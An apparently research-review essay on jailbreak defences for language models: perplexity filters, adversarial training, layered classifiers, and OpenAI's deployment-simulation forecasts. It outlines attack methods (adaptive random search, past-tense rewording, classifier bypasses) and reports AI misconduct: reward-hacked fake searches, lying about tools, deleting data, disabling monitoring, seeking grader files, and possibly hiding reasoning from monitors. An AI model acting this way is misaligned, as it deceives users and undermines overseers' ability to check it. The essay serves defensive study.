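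Even so, the middle column describes a common situation. The Sapienza students copied strings from published research and could not adapt them. A filter that stops almost every copied string protects a company against people like them, unless someone publishes an adapted set.

### How to test a filter

Chao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that anyone testing such a defence should use attacks made for it. Attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, so a measured rate of 0% with them does not rule out a higher worst-case rate.

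A weak adaptive attack can also make a filter look more effective than it is. In 2023, an earlier team adapted its search to a perplexity filter and reported low success rates, even on a model with little safety training. Boreiko and colleagues' first attempts with random search were also weak, and they improved the attack only after talking to the people who had invented it. If they had given up sooner, they would have published a reassuringly low success rate. Testers should therefore report how much computation and effort they spent adapting the attack, and treat a failure to break the filter as evidence only about attacks of that strength.

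Filters also need to be tested on attacks that were fluent from the start. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and ran them through a perplexity filter at five settings. The filter flagged none. They report no detections in 3,000 records, but these are the same 100 prompts, each counted once for every combination of six models and five settings. A filter that catches 1% of such jailbreaks would still have more than a one-in-three chance of missing all 100. The researchers also chose prompts that read like ordinary text, so the result confirms limits the filter's inventors had already described.

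The audit included other defences that rely on the peculiarities of optimised strings. One changes random characters, on the assumption that a small alteration will break the string. Another deletes text from the end of the message, where such strings usually appear. On average across six models, the fluent jailbreaks succeeded 13.3% of the time with no defence, 15.2% with random character changes, and 13.2% with deletion.

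The character changes seemed to make Microsoft's Phi-4 less safe, raising the attacks' success rate from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the damaged text no longer resembled the requests that Phi-4 had learned to refuse. The increase could also be due to chance. It was the largest among 30 comparisons, and one or two differences this statistically strong would be unsurprising among that many even if no defence had any effect.

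### Honest messages that the filter rejects

A company could make the filter stricter. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the limit so that only 95% of natural text passed, random search had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B. But a filter that rejects one natural passage in 20 would drive users away.

Even the original limit may be a problem for long messages. If one in a thousand eight-token runs scores above the limit, a pasted document of 8,000 tokens should contain about eight such runs, and one is enough for a rejection. These runs would probably cluster in some documents, so many long messages would still pass. The researchers checked the filter on ordinary instructions that averaged only 30 tokens.

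Other languages fare much worse than English. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests and recorded how many the filter rejected:

| Language | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% |
| French | 37.7% |
| German | 29.0% |
| Spanish | 26.3% |
| Turkish | 17.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% |
| English, Japanese | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Korean | 0.0% |

The requests were harmful, but the score depends only on which tokens follow which, so harmless sentences in the same languages would probably score about as badly. Boreiko and colleagues call the rejection rates relatively low for most of the simpler languages. That description is too favorable, because the filter would reject more than a quarter of Spanish messages.

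The pattern doesn't depend on how rare a language is. Finnish and Hungarian build long words from many parts, and an English-centred system splits those words into fragments that seldom occur together in English data. The same system tends to break Chinese and Korean into single characters or smaller pieces, which may make each pair easier to predict. None of the languages tested is rare, and speakers of smaller languages written in the Latin alphabet could fare as badly as Finns. A company could add more languages to the counts, but each one would also give attackers more bigrams to use.

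Computer code presents a similar choice. The trillion tokens included a large collection of programs, so common code should pass. But adapted attacks on most of the models Boreiko and colleagues examined drew heavily on bigrams from that collection, and removing it would block honest programmers along with the attacks. The researchers give no rejection rate for code.

They don't give one for typing errors either. The arithmetic suggests that one misspelt word would usually pass, because common pairs nearby offset a rare one. Several mistakes close together could push a run over the limit, as could a serial number, a chemical name or a password. People who type badly or write in a second language would be most at risk.

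*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compared a perplexity filter with other defences. Used alone, the filter cut the success of five attacks by an average of 19.2% and lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by 8.9%. These are relative changes, so a 20% cut takes a success rate from 50% to 40%. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta trained on examples of attacks, cut success by 54.0% and quality by only 0.8%. The comparison is a little unfair to the perplexity filter because only two of the five attacks used optimised strings. The other three used readable text, as most attackers do.

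### Layered defences in 2025 and 2026

Developers can now combine defences, for example by screening the message with a classifier, rewriting it, and checking the reply before the user sees it. Luo and Han tested combinations of 15 defences and recommended three combinations, which cut attack success by 87% to 97%. On two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the same combinations cut it by 85% to 100%. They also rejected between 1.2% and 8.0% of 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, while the undefended models rejected none.

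A perplexity filter added little protection to a set of three good classifiers. The classifiers alone cut attack success by 94.2%. Adding the filter raised that reduction to 95.4%, but also increased the loss of answer quality from 9.9% to 11.5%.

Extra layers of defense help less than multiplying their individual miss rates would suggest, because they often miss the same attacks. With Prompt Guard, attacks kept 46% of their original success rate, and with a larger classifier they kept about 30%. If the two filters' mistakes were unrelated, attacks would have kept about 14% against both together, but they kept 18%. This is only a rough check, since the published figures are averages over different attacks. However, an adaptive attacker would look for the inputs that every layer misses.

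Luo and Han did not test attackers who adapt to the defences. They chose attacks that worked well on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may have left out attacks aimed at particular defences. Their 97% therefore measures how the layers handle known attacks that nobody has adjusted, and is comparable to the middle column of Boreiko's results, where the success rate of random search fell from 89% to zero.

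Public evidence on adaptive attacks against layered systems is limited, but it agrees with the work on filters. Nasr and colleagues had already beaten published defences with adapted attacks. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) also beat two systems in commercial use. Their automated search found jailbreaks that worked across many requests despite Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and it also beat the classifier that screens messages to OpenAI's GPT-5.

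The search triggered many flags before it succeeded. Davies and colleagues conclude that a company is unlikely to stop such an attack by judging each message separately, and that it should also monitor large batches of messages. To see why this could work, suppose that a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and that a company suspends any account with five flags. If the errors were independent, someone who sent 200 harmless messages would have about a two-in-a-million chance of being suspended. A search program that had half its attempts flagged would be suspended after about ten attempts.

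In practice, mistaken flags are not independent. A toxicologist might collect five in a morning, so a person should review the account before closing it. An attacker can also spread a search over many accounts, and Google has seen groups that register new ones automatically. If the attacker can do most of the search on a downloaded model, the company will see only the final attempts. Monitoring is much better at catching the person who discovers a jailbreak than the people who use it afterwards, since someone who already has a working jailbreak may need to send only one message.

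## Does fixing failures on unnatural inputs protect against natural ones?

Unlike a filter, adversarial training changes the model itself, so a developer might train on optimised strings, even if no user will ever send one, to try to repair a weakness that natural jailbreaks also exploit. But the model may learn only to recognise such strings.

To find out, a researcher can train one copy of a model on unnatural attacks and another on natural attacks, then test both on natural attacks:

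transfer = improvement from unnatural training ÷ improvement from natural training

A value near 1 means the unnatural examples worked as well as natural ones, and a value near 0 means they did almost nothing to help the model resist natural attacks. The test also has to include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything will resist every attack.

### Three classifiers

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, made this comparison for classifiers of text, network traffic and malware. They wanted to know whether unrealistic examples, which are faster to produce, could replace realistic ones. Their realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to produce an example as the fastest unrealistic attack on the same task. The gap was widest for malware, where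 a realistic attack has to alter a program and run it in isolation to check that it still works. At the reported speeds, producing 1,500 malware examples takes about 19 hours with the realistic attack and three seconds with the unrealistic one.

For text, the unrealistic attack misspells the words that most influence the classifier. The two realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms. A spelling corrector removed 87.4% of the successful misspelling attacks but only 7.3% of the successful TextFooler attacks. The table shows each classifier's accuracy under PWWS attacks.

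| Dataset | No attack training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on TextFooler | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% | 0.48 |
| Offensive tweets | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% | 0.36 |
| News topics | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% | 0.56 |

The PWWS attack is a fair test because neither copy of the classifier saw it during training. Training on misspellings gave roughly a third to a half of the benefit of training on synonyms, and using four times as many misspelled examples did not close the gap. Even with realistic training, the best film-review classifier still got nearly three quarters of the attacked reviews wrong.

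The second task was to detect traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The unrealistic attack changed the traffic statistics freely and produced impossible combinations, such as totals that did not add up. The realistic attack, FENCE, adjusted related figures together. Training on the impossible traffic raised accuracy against FENCE to 100% on all three datasets, from 0%, 84.85% and 70.84%. Training on FENCE itself also reached 100%, but reduced performance on ordinary traffic more. FENCE relies on gradients, so these perfect scores might partly reflect gradients that no longer guide the attack well, the problem Athalye and colleagues found in image defences.

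Training on unrealistic examples did almost nothing to protect the malware detector against the realistic attack. Its accuracy against that attack was 76.25% at first, between 75.35% and 76.83% after training on three kinds of unrealistic example, and 95.24% after training on realistic ones. Quadrupling the number of unrealistic examples made no difference. One of the three unrealistic attacks obeyed every rule about valid files that the researchers had specified, but training on it didn't help either.

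Dyrmishi and colleagues explain these differences by where each attack moves an input. A classifier represents an input as a list of numbers, so an attack is a move from one point to another. If u is the realistic move and v the unrealistic one, then

cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

which is 1 when the moves point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnets, about 0.9 for text and 0.39 for malware. The botnet attacks also relied most heavily on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port. The realistic malware attack moved files much further than the unrealistic ones did.

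Direction cannot be the whole explanation, because the realistic and unrealistic attacks were about as similar in direction for text as for botnets, yet the results were very different. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the text result to coverage. The synonym attacks spread over a wider region than the misspellings, so adding more misspelled examples still left parts of that region uncovered. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it after seeing the results, which came from only three fields. It also fits the botnet data imperfectly, because on two of the datasets the realistic attack moved inputs about four times as far as the unrealistic one.

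### Natural questions that safety training misses

Chatbots also have regions of input that safety training leaves untouched. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2025) looked for them in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* by working backwards from harmful answers. They had a model without safety training answer 100 harmful requests, then asked GPT-4o for questions that would lead to those answers, collecting about 1,000 questions per request. They never told GPT-4o to write a jailbreak, and they did not adjust the questions after seeing how the target model replied.

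A question counted as working if it drew an unsafe reply at least three times out of four. At least one question worked for 82% of the requests on GPT-4 and 93% on GPT-3.5, while simple paraphrases of the original request worked for 41% and 66%.

These rates depend on having 1,000 tries. In a separate test, GPT-4o refused all 100 original requests but answered at least one of the related questions for 89% of them. It answered ten or more for 68% of the requests, and 100 or more for only 8%. On average about 36 questions in 1,000 succeeded, so somebody who asked one would usually get a refusal. The questions are also less ordinary than they look, because they contain details taken from the harmful answers, which a person who needed the answer might not know.

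Changing the tense of a harmful request can be enough to make a model comply. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used a language model to reword harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the original requests, 57% when each was reworded once, and 88% when it was given up to 20 rewordings of each.

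"Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?" also compares past-tense rewording with GCG strings that Chao and colleagues optimized on Vicuna, using a stricter judge. The two methods did equally well on GPT-3.5, but on the newer GPT-4o the strings worked for 1% of requests and the past tense for 65%. Whatever OpenAI had done to stop the strings did not stop a simple rewording. R2D2, an open model trained specifically against GCG strings, complied with 23% of plain requests and 98% of those in the past tense.

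### Training on strings, rewrites and numbers

The past-tense result does not show whether R2D2's training had helped against other natural attacks. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca et al., 2025) compared R2D2 with other versions of the same base model, Zephyr-7B. One had been trained on persuasive rewrites, in which a language model rewords a harmful request using tactics such as an appeal to authority.

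Others had trained models on inputs that nobody could type. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes more numbers, called activations, as it processes the text. A training program can slightly change either set of numbers until the model complies, then train it to refuse despite the change. The changed numbers need not correspond to any text.

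| Training | GCG strings | Persuasive rewrites | PAIR rewrites | Human-written jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| GCG strings (R2D2) | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 45.0% | 33.6% |
| Persuasive rewrites | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 57.5% | 94.0% |
| Altered embeddings | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 50.8% |
| Altered activations, strict version | 20.0% | 30.0% | 27.5% | 15.0% | 38.4% |
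| Altered activations, lenient version | 45.0% | 62.5% | 85.0% | 80.0% | 93.2% |
| Rewrites with altered embeddings | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 74.0% |

Training on strings cut the success of human-written jailbreaks by 55 points, compared with 42.5 for training on persuasive rewrites, which gives a transfer ratio of about 1.3. But R2D2, the model trained on strings, answered only a third of the harmless requests, so some of its resistance probably came from refusing more of everything. The model trained on rewrites answered 94% of them. The test also used only 40 harmful requests, so the gap between the two models on human-written jailbreaks amounts to five requests.

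The two versions with altered activations show the same trade-off. The strict version resisted most human-written jailbreaks but refused most harmless requests, while the lenient one remained useful but was easy to jailbreak.

Training only on readable attacks protected against GCG's strings even less reliably. It lowered GCG's success rate on Zephyr from 85% to 55%, but left three other models about as vulnerable as before. Their rates went from 47.5% to 52.5%, from 70% to 67.5%, and from 70% to 80%.

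Training on altered embeddings gave the best evidence that unnatural inputs can protect against natural attacks. It cut the success rate of human-written jailbreaks from between 82.5% and 100% to 5% or less on all four models. PAIR, which rewords the whole request, still succeeded between 42.5% and 72.5% of the time. This may be because human-written jailbreaks usually put a template around a request without changing its wording. A model trained to refuse many distorted versions of a request may recognise it inside a template but not when it is reworded. R2D2 doesn't fit this explanation, since it resisted PAIR better than it resisted the templates.

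*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why training on altered embeddings helps. It proves, for a greatly simplified model, that larger alterations give a better guarantee against hostile text added to the end of an input. The proof does not cover attacks that rewrite the input.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that models have two kinds of weakness. Model-specific weaknesses are quirks of one model, which optimised strings exploit. Data-specific weaknesses come from natural prompts that safety training did not cover, and they tend to appear in many models because developers train on much the same text.

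They used a language model to expose the second kind. The model can fill in a prompt to match a given harmful reply, and the method is similar to that of Addepalli and colleagues. They then trained copies of Llama 3 8B and attacked them with 100 requests.

| Training | GCG strings | Random character changes | PAIR rewrites | Filled-in prompts | Broken by any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 30% | 98% | 100% |
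| Altered embeddings | 4% | 0% | 13% | 88% | 88% |
| Filled-in prompts | 20% | 88% | 13% | 23% | 88% |
| Both | 8% | 0% | 8% | 32% | 36% |

Each kind of training left a serious weakness where the other protected well, and only combining them fixed most of both weaknesses. The comparison favours training on filled-in prompts, because the same method produced one of the tests. PAIR is a fairer test because none of the model copies had trained on it, and training on natural and unnatural inputs worked equally well against it.

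The cost argument also changes for chatbots. Dyrmishi and colleagues considered unrealistic examples because they were cheap, but optimised strings are expensive. Dékány and colleagues estimate that training Zephyr on them cost $192, compared with about $20 for altered embeddings, $9 for persuasive rewrites and $11 for rewrites with altered embeddings. The last of these gave much better protection, but the other three models trained this way answered only 40% to 47% of the harmless requests. Strings are therefore hard to justify as a cheap substitute for natural attacks, though altered embeddings could still serve as one.

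### Variety matters more than quantity

The malware result suggested that more of the wrong examples would not help, and tests on chatbots support this. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on altered activations and scored its replies for harmfulness. The standard method alters activations to push the model towards one fixed harmful reply. Training this way lowered the average harmfulness score under GCG attacks from 49.9 to 6.9, but only from 23.3 to 19.9 when the attacker hid the request in code.

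Chen and colleagues instead searched for many alterations that each changed the model's behaviour in a different way. This lowered the scores to 1.3 for GCG and 6.3 for code. In a further test, 64 varied alterations worked as well as the full set of 512. After training, the model refused 12.5% of borderline harmless requests, up from 5.6%. With the standard method, it refused 21.5%.

The strength of the attack used in training also matters. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that models of all sizes trained against GCG also resisted beam search, a weaker attack. Training on random tokens, which are just as unnatural, lowered GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75% but helped larger ones less. Training a large model on unnatural examples seems to help little unless they expose real failures.

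A model that does well against a fixed list of attacks may still fail against later ones. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* describes an attacker trained to invent new jailbreak strategies using ideas from research papers. The attacker's single-message prompts succeeded 57% of the time against a model hardened with altered activations.

### Harmless examples that look like attacks

Jiang and colleagues used tactics found in chat logs to build WildJailbreak, a training set of plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless counterparts of both. The harmless counterpart of a jailbreak might be an innocent question set in an elaborate invented scenario. The team trained copies of Llama 2 7B on different parts of the set, mixed with ordinary instructions. All the examples are readable, so this experiment tests transfer between plain and elaborate language.

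| Safety examples | Plain harmful requests answered | Generated jailbreaks that worked | "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks that worked | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak style, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Both styles, harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
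| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on plain requests gave little protection against generated jailbreaks. Training on jailbreaks gave more protection against plain requests, but the model still answered a fifth of them. A developer who concentrates on jailbreaks and neglects plain requests could therefore leave the model vulnerable to the easiest form of misuse.

The model trained only on harmful examples refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. It was also more than twice as vulnerable to "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks as the model trained on all four kinds of examples, even though it resisted the generated jailbreaks almost perfectly. It had probably learned to recognize the style of the generated attacks. The model trained on all four kinds also had harmless examples in that style, so it probably couldn't rely on style to decide when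 to refuse and had to pay more attention to the request.

### Shared cause or patch for one pattern?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion patched GPT-3.5 by training it to refuse past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, then tested it on 50 others. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the past-tense attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but the share of borderline harmless requests that the model refused rose from 3% to 22%. With 2% refusals, the attack still worked 24% of the time, and the model refused 6% of the harmless requests. The fix carried over to new topics, so the model had not just memorised the requests. But the results don't show that it would also work against harmful requests that are translated or framed as role-play.

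If training repairs a weakness that many attacks share, it should lower the success of very different kinds of attack, including new ones designed against the retrained model. The model should also still answer harmless requests that resemble the training attacks. If the training is only a patch, failures return after a modest change of wording, or the model starts refusing harmless inputs with the same surface features. By this standard, R2D2's training looks largely like a patch. Training on altered embeddings comes closer to repairing a shared weakness, but the protection doesn't extend to rewritten requests, and the model refuses too much.

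Researchers have also looked inside the model for a cause that jailbreaks share. The simplest theory is that every jailbreak weakens a single signal that leads the model to refuse. One training method removes this signal and teaches the model to refuse without it. When Chen and colleagues tried the method on Qwen2.5-7B, the harmfulness score fell from 49.9 to 6.2 for GCG, but only from 23.3 to 18.9 for requests hidden in code. If the theory were right, the score for requests hidden in code should have fallen much further.

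*HARC* (2026) reports separate internal signals for recognising harm and for refusing, and finds that three attacks affect them in three ways:

| Attack | Recognition of harm | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| "Do Anything Now" role-play | Intact | Suppressed |
| PAIR rewrites | Suppressed | Active |
| Request hidden in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

A model may comply with a role-play prompt because it detects the harm but doesn't act on it, and with a rewritten request because it doesn't detect the harm at all. Training that fixes one of these failures may not fix the other. *NeuroBreak* (2025) describes a similar split, in which several families of attack exploited one internal pathway and rewritten instructions exploited another. That finding comes from one expert's case study, but it is consistent with PAIR still succeeding against models trained on altered embeddings.

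Optimised strings appear to have much in common. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) generated 1,200 strings on a small Google model, each for a single harmful request, and found that most also worked on some other requests. This makes it reasonable to expect a fix for some strings to help against others, as it did for beam search.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) argues that most new jailbreaks recombine a limited set of older skills, and reports that training a model on varied combinations of those skills protects it well against attacks it has not seen. If this is right, a developer who finds a failure on a strange string should first work out which skill the string uses. The string would be a useful training example if it relies on a disguise that is also common in readable jailbreaks, but if it exploits a quirk of a single model,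 training on it would mostly protect that model against similar strings.

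## How well does replaying real traffic predict failures after release?

A developer who has trained a model against many attacks still doesn't know how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), reports that the model broke the company's harassment rules on about 18% of a set of difficult prompts built from cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly. For typical traffic, OpenAI forecast that 0.056% of replies would break those rules, a rate about 300 times lower.

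The forecast came from deployment simulation, in which researchers use an unreleased OpenAI model to rerun recent real conversations. This method is the strongest case for testing with realistic inputs, because OpenAI can check the predictions once people start using the model.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues work in five steps:

1. They sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, they keep the conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
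2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. A grading model checks the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Suppose a user is planning a holiday with ChatGPT and asks whether it checked the hotel's prices. The current model answers that it didn't. The researchers remove that answer and have the candidate model write its own. If the candidate falsely claims to have run a search, the grader flags the reply.

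The team used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven covered harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the most demanding test, since the forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. The team registered predictions before the model came out in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. The new predictions came after the release but were still blind, because no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

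### Better at direction than at size

For nine of the categories, OpenAI already had a set of real prompts it had selected because they caused failures. Williams and colleagues compared simulation with these prompts on the 13 cases in which the real rate of a behaviour changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and the selected prompts in seven (54%). The two methods disagreed in five cases, and simulation was right in all five.

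Three of those five disagreements concerned extremist content. No model failed any prompt in OpenAI's extremism set, so the set showed no change between models, while the real rate rose 18-fold, fell by more than half, and then rose more than fivefold. The real rate never exceeded 4.6 per 100,000 replies, but a fixed set of prompts that every model passes could not have revealed even a large increase.

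A developer can't rely on the 92% figure when deciding whether to release a model, because nobody knows in advance which rates will change by that much. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those with little change, simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 (74%) and the selected prompts did so in 16 (59%).

Predicting the size of a rate is harder. The researchers measured each error as a ratio:

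error factor = the larger of the forecast and observed rates ÷ the smaller

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15. On a logarithmic scale, the predicted and observed rates across 60 forecasts had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

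The high correlation is limited evidence of accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are 100 times as common as others and any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will score well. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

The team's main registered hypothesis was that simulation would beat this assumption of no change, and it did not (p = 0.66). Simulation gave the better forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but some of its errors were large. The table gives examples, in cases per 100,000 replies.

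| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it forecast a sizeable drop in harassment when the real rate rose slightly. It was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where the change was smaller. Williams and colleagues think the simulation has a fixed bias, which matters most when there is little real change to detect. Still, assuming no change can never warn a developer that a new model is worse, so simulation is more useful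 for that purpose than its overall score suggests.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The largest miss was for calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score in training without doing what its trainers wanted. The answer may be correct, but the user gets a false impression of where it came from.

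Calculator hacking is also a good example of what realistic inputs can reveal. Nobody had written a test for it because nobody had thought of it. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 traffic and concluded that it would have found the problem before release. But this is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common and by then already known to the team.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have given a closer estimate, about three times too low.

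There are two ways for such a forecast to go wrong. The simulated environment may differ from the real product, for instance because a web search returns something different. Or people may bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these by also running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment:

forecast ÷ observed rate = (rate on old conversations ÷ rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations ÷ observed rate)

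Both rates in the first bracket come from the simulation, so that bracket measures the effect of using old conversations. The second bracket compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of traffic, so it measures the error from the environment. These two errors can partly cancel. If using old conversations multiplies a forecast by 1.5 and the environment halves it, the forecast ends up only 25% too low.

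The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The team mainly blames the software it used to generate replies, which differed from the live product's, and has since corrected this. Using more recent conversations might reduce the other kind of error, because rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models. This evidence is weaker because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks.

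Privacy protection may also introduce errors. OpenAI removes identifying details before replaying a conversation, and it suspects that this caused false alarms for fabricated facts in the GPT-5.5 forecasts. It described the whole process as "still experimental".

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they edit files, run programs and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model do these things freely could cause real damage, so Williams and colleagues had another model make up the result of each action. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, asking a judge to tell the simulated ending of a session from the real one. When the simulating model had no extra information, the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it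 stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Realistic inputs also reduce evaluation awareness, which can distort a test even if the testers chose exactly the right mix of topics.

Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had separate copies of the model sort sessions into tests and real use. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. They also looked for metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. For example, reasoning about whether hidden checks will catch a shortcut is metagaming, even if the model has not decided whether the situation is real.

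| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions sorted as tests | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.84% to 76.0% |

In most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests, users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

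A model may recognise that it is being tested without writing so. GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test during tests of ability, yet its copies identified nearly all of those sessions as tests. OpenAI found a more worrying case in o3. In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs partway through training to 2.7% in the released version, and bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not tell whether o3 had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

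The same doubt applies to a result in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. In tests other than jailbreak tests, Beam remarked on being tested about as often as it did when given deployment prompts, which Reflection, the company that makes Beam, took from WildChat. People wrote all the conversations in the non-agentic tests, so handcrafted tests don't always prompt such remarks. But Reflection acknowledges that a model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it. In a separate test of DNA design, Beam searched its workspace for files whose names suggested a grader or the expected answers.

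Replay may become less convincing as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff with two models. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The 0.76% is an imperfect baseline because several models had produced the original sessions, but Astra may have noticed flaws in the simulation. When a judge compared Astra's replayed sessions with the originals, it mistook the replay for the real session 42.6% of the time.

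Handcrafted scenarios still did much worse. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how long the model reasoned. Partly for that reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

The replayed coding tasks produced 34 flags for severe misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol. Severe actions included deleting cloud data without asking and turning off monitoring. Astra's advantage grew slightly when tasks on which either model's output referred to being tested were left out, so those remarks don't explain it. The monitor's reliance on the models' reasoning is a greater concern, because OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. Astra's lower count could therefore partly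 reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

Perfect realism would not eliminate evaluation awareness, because real use can also look artificial. In an online discussion of their paper, Williams and colleagues say that tool errors and unexpected file changes often trigger this awareness, and both happen in ordinary work.

### Forecasts from public logs

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested this approach with about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had five newer OpenAI models write the final replies, then compared the models' rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's private traffic.

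Failure rates predicted from old WildChat conversations had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate on these conversations as in real use, even though the original conversations were with models released long before the behavior appeared. Old messages can therefore reveal new faults in a new model.

Recent private traffic still gave better forecasts than WildChat, with an average error factor of 1.75 versus 2.44 in the comparison by Williams and colleagues. Forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

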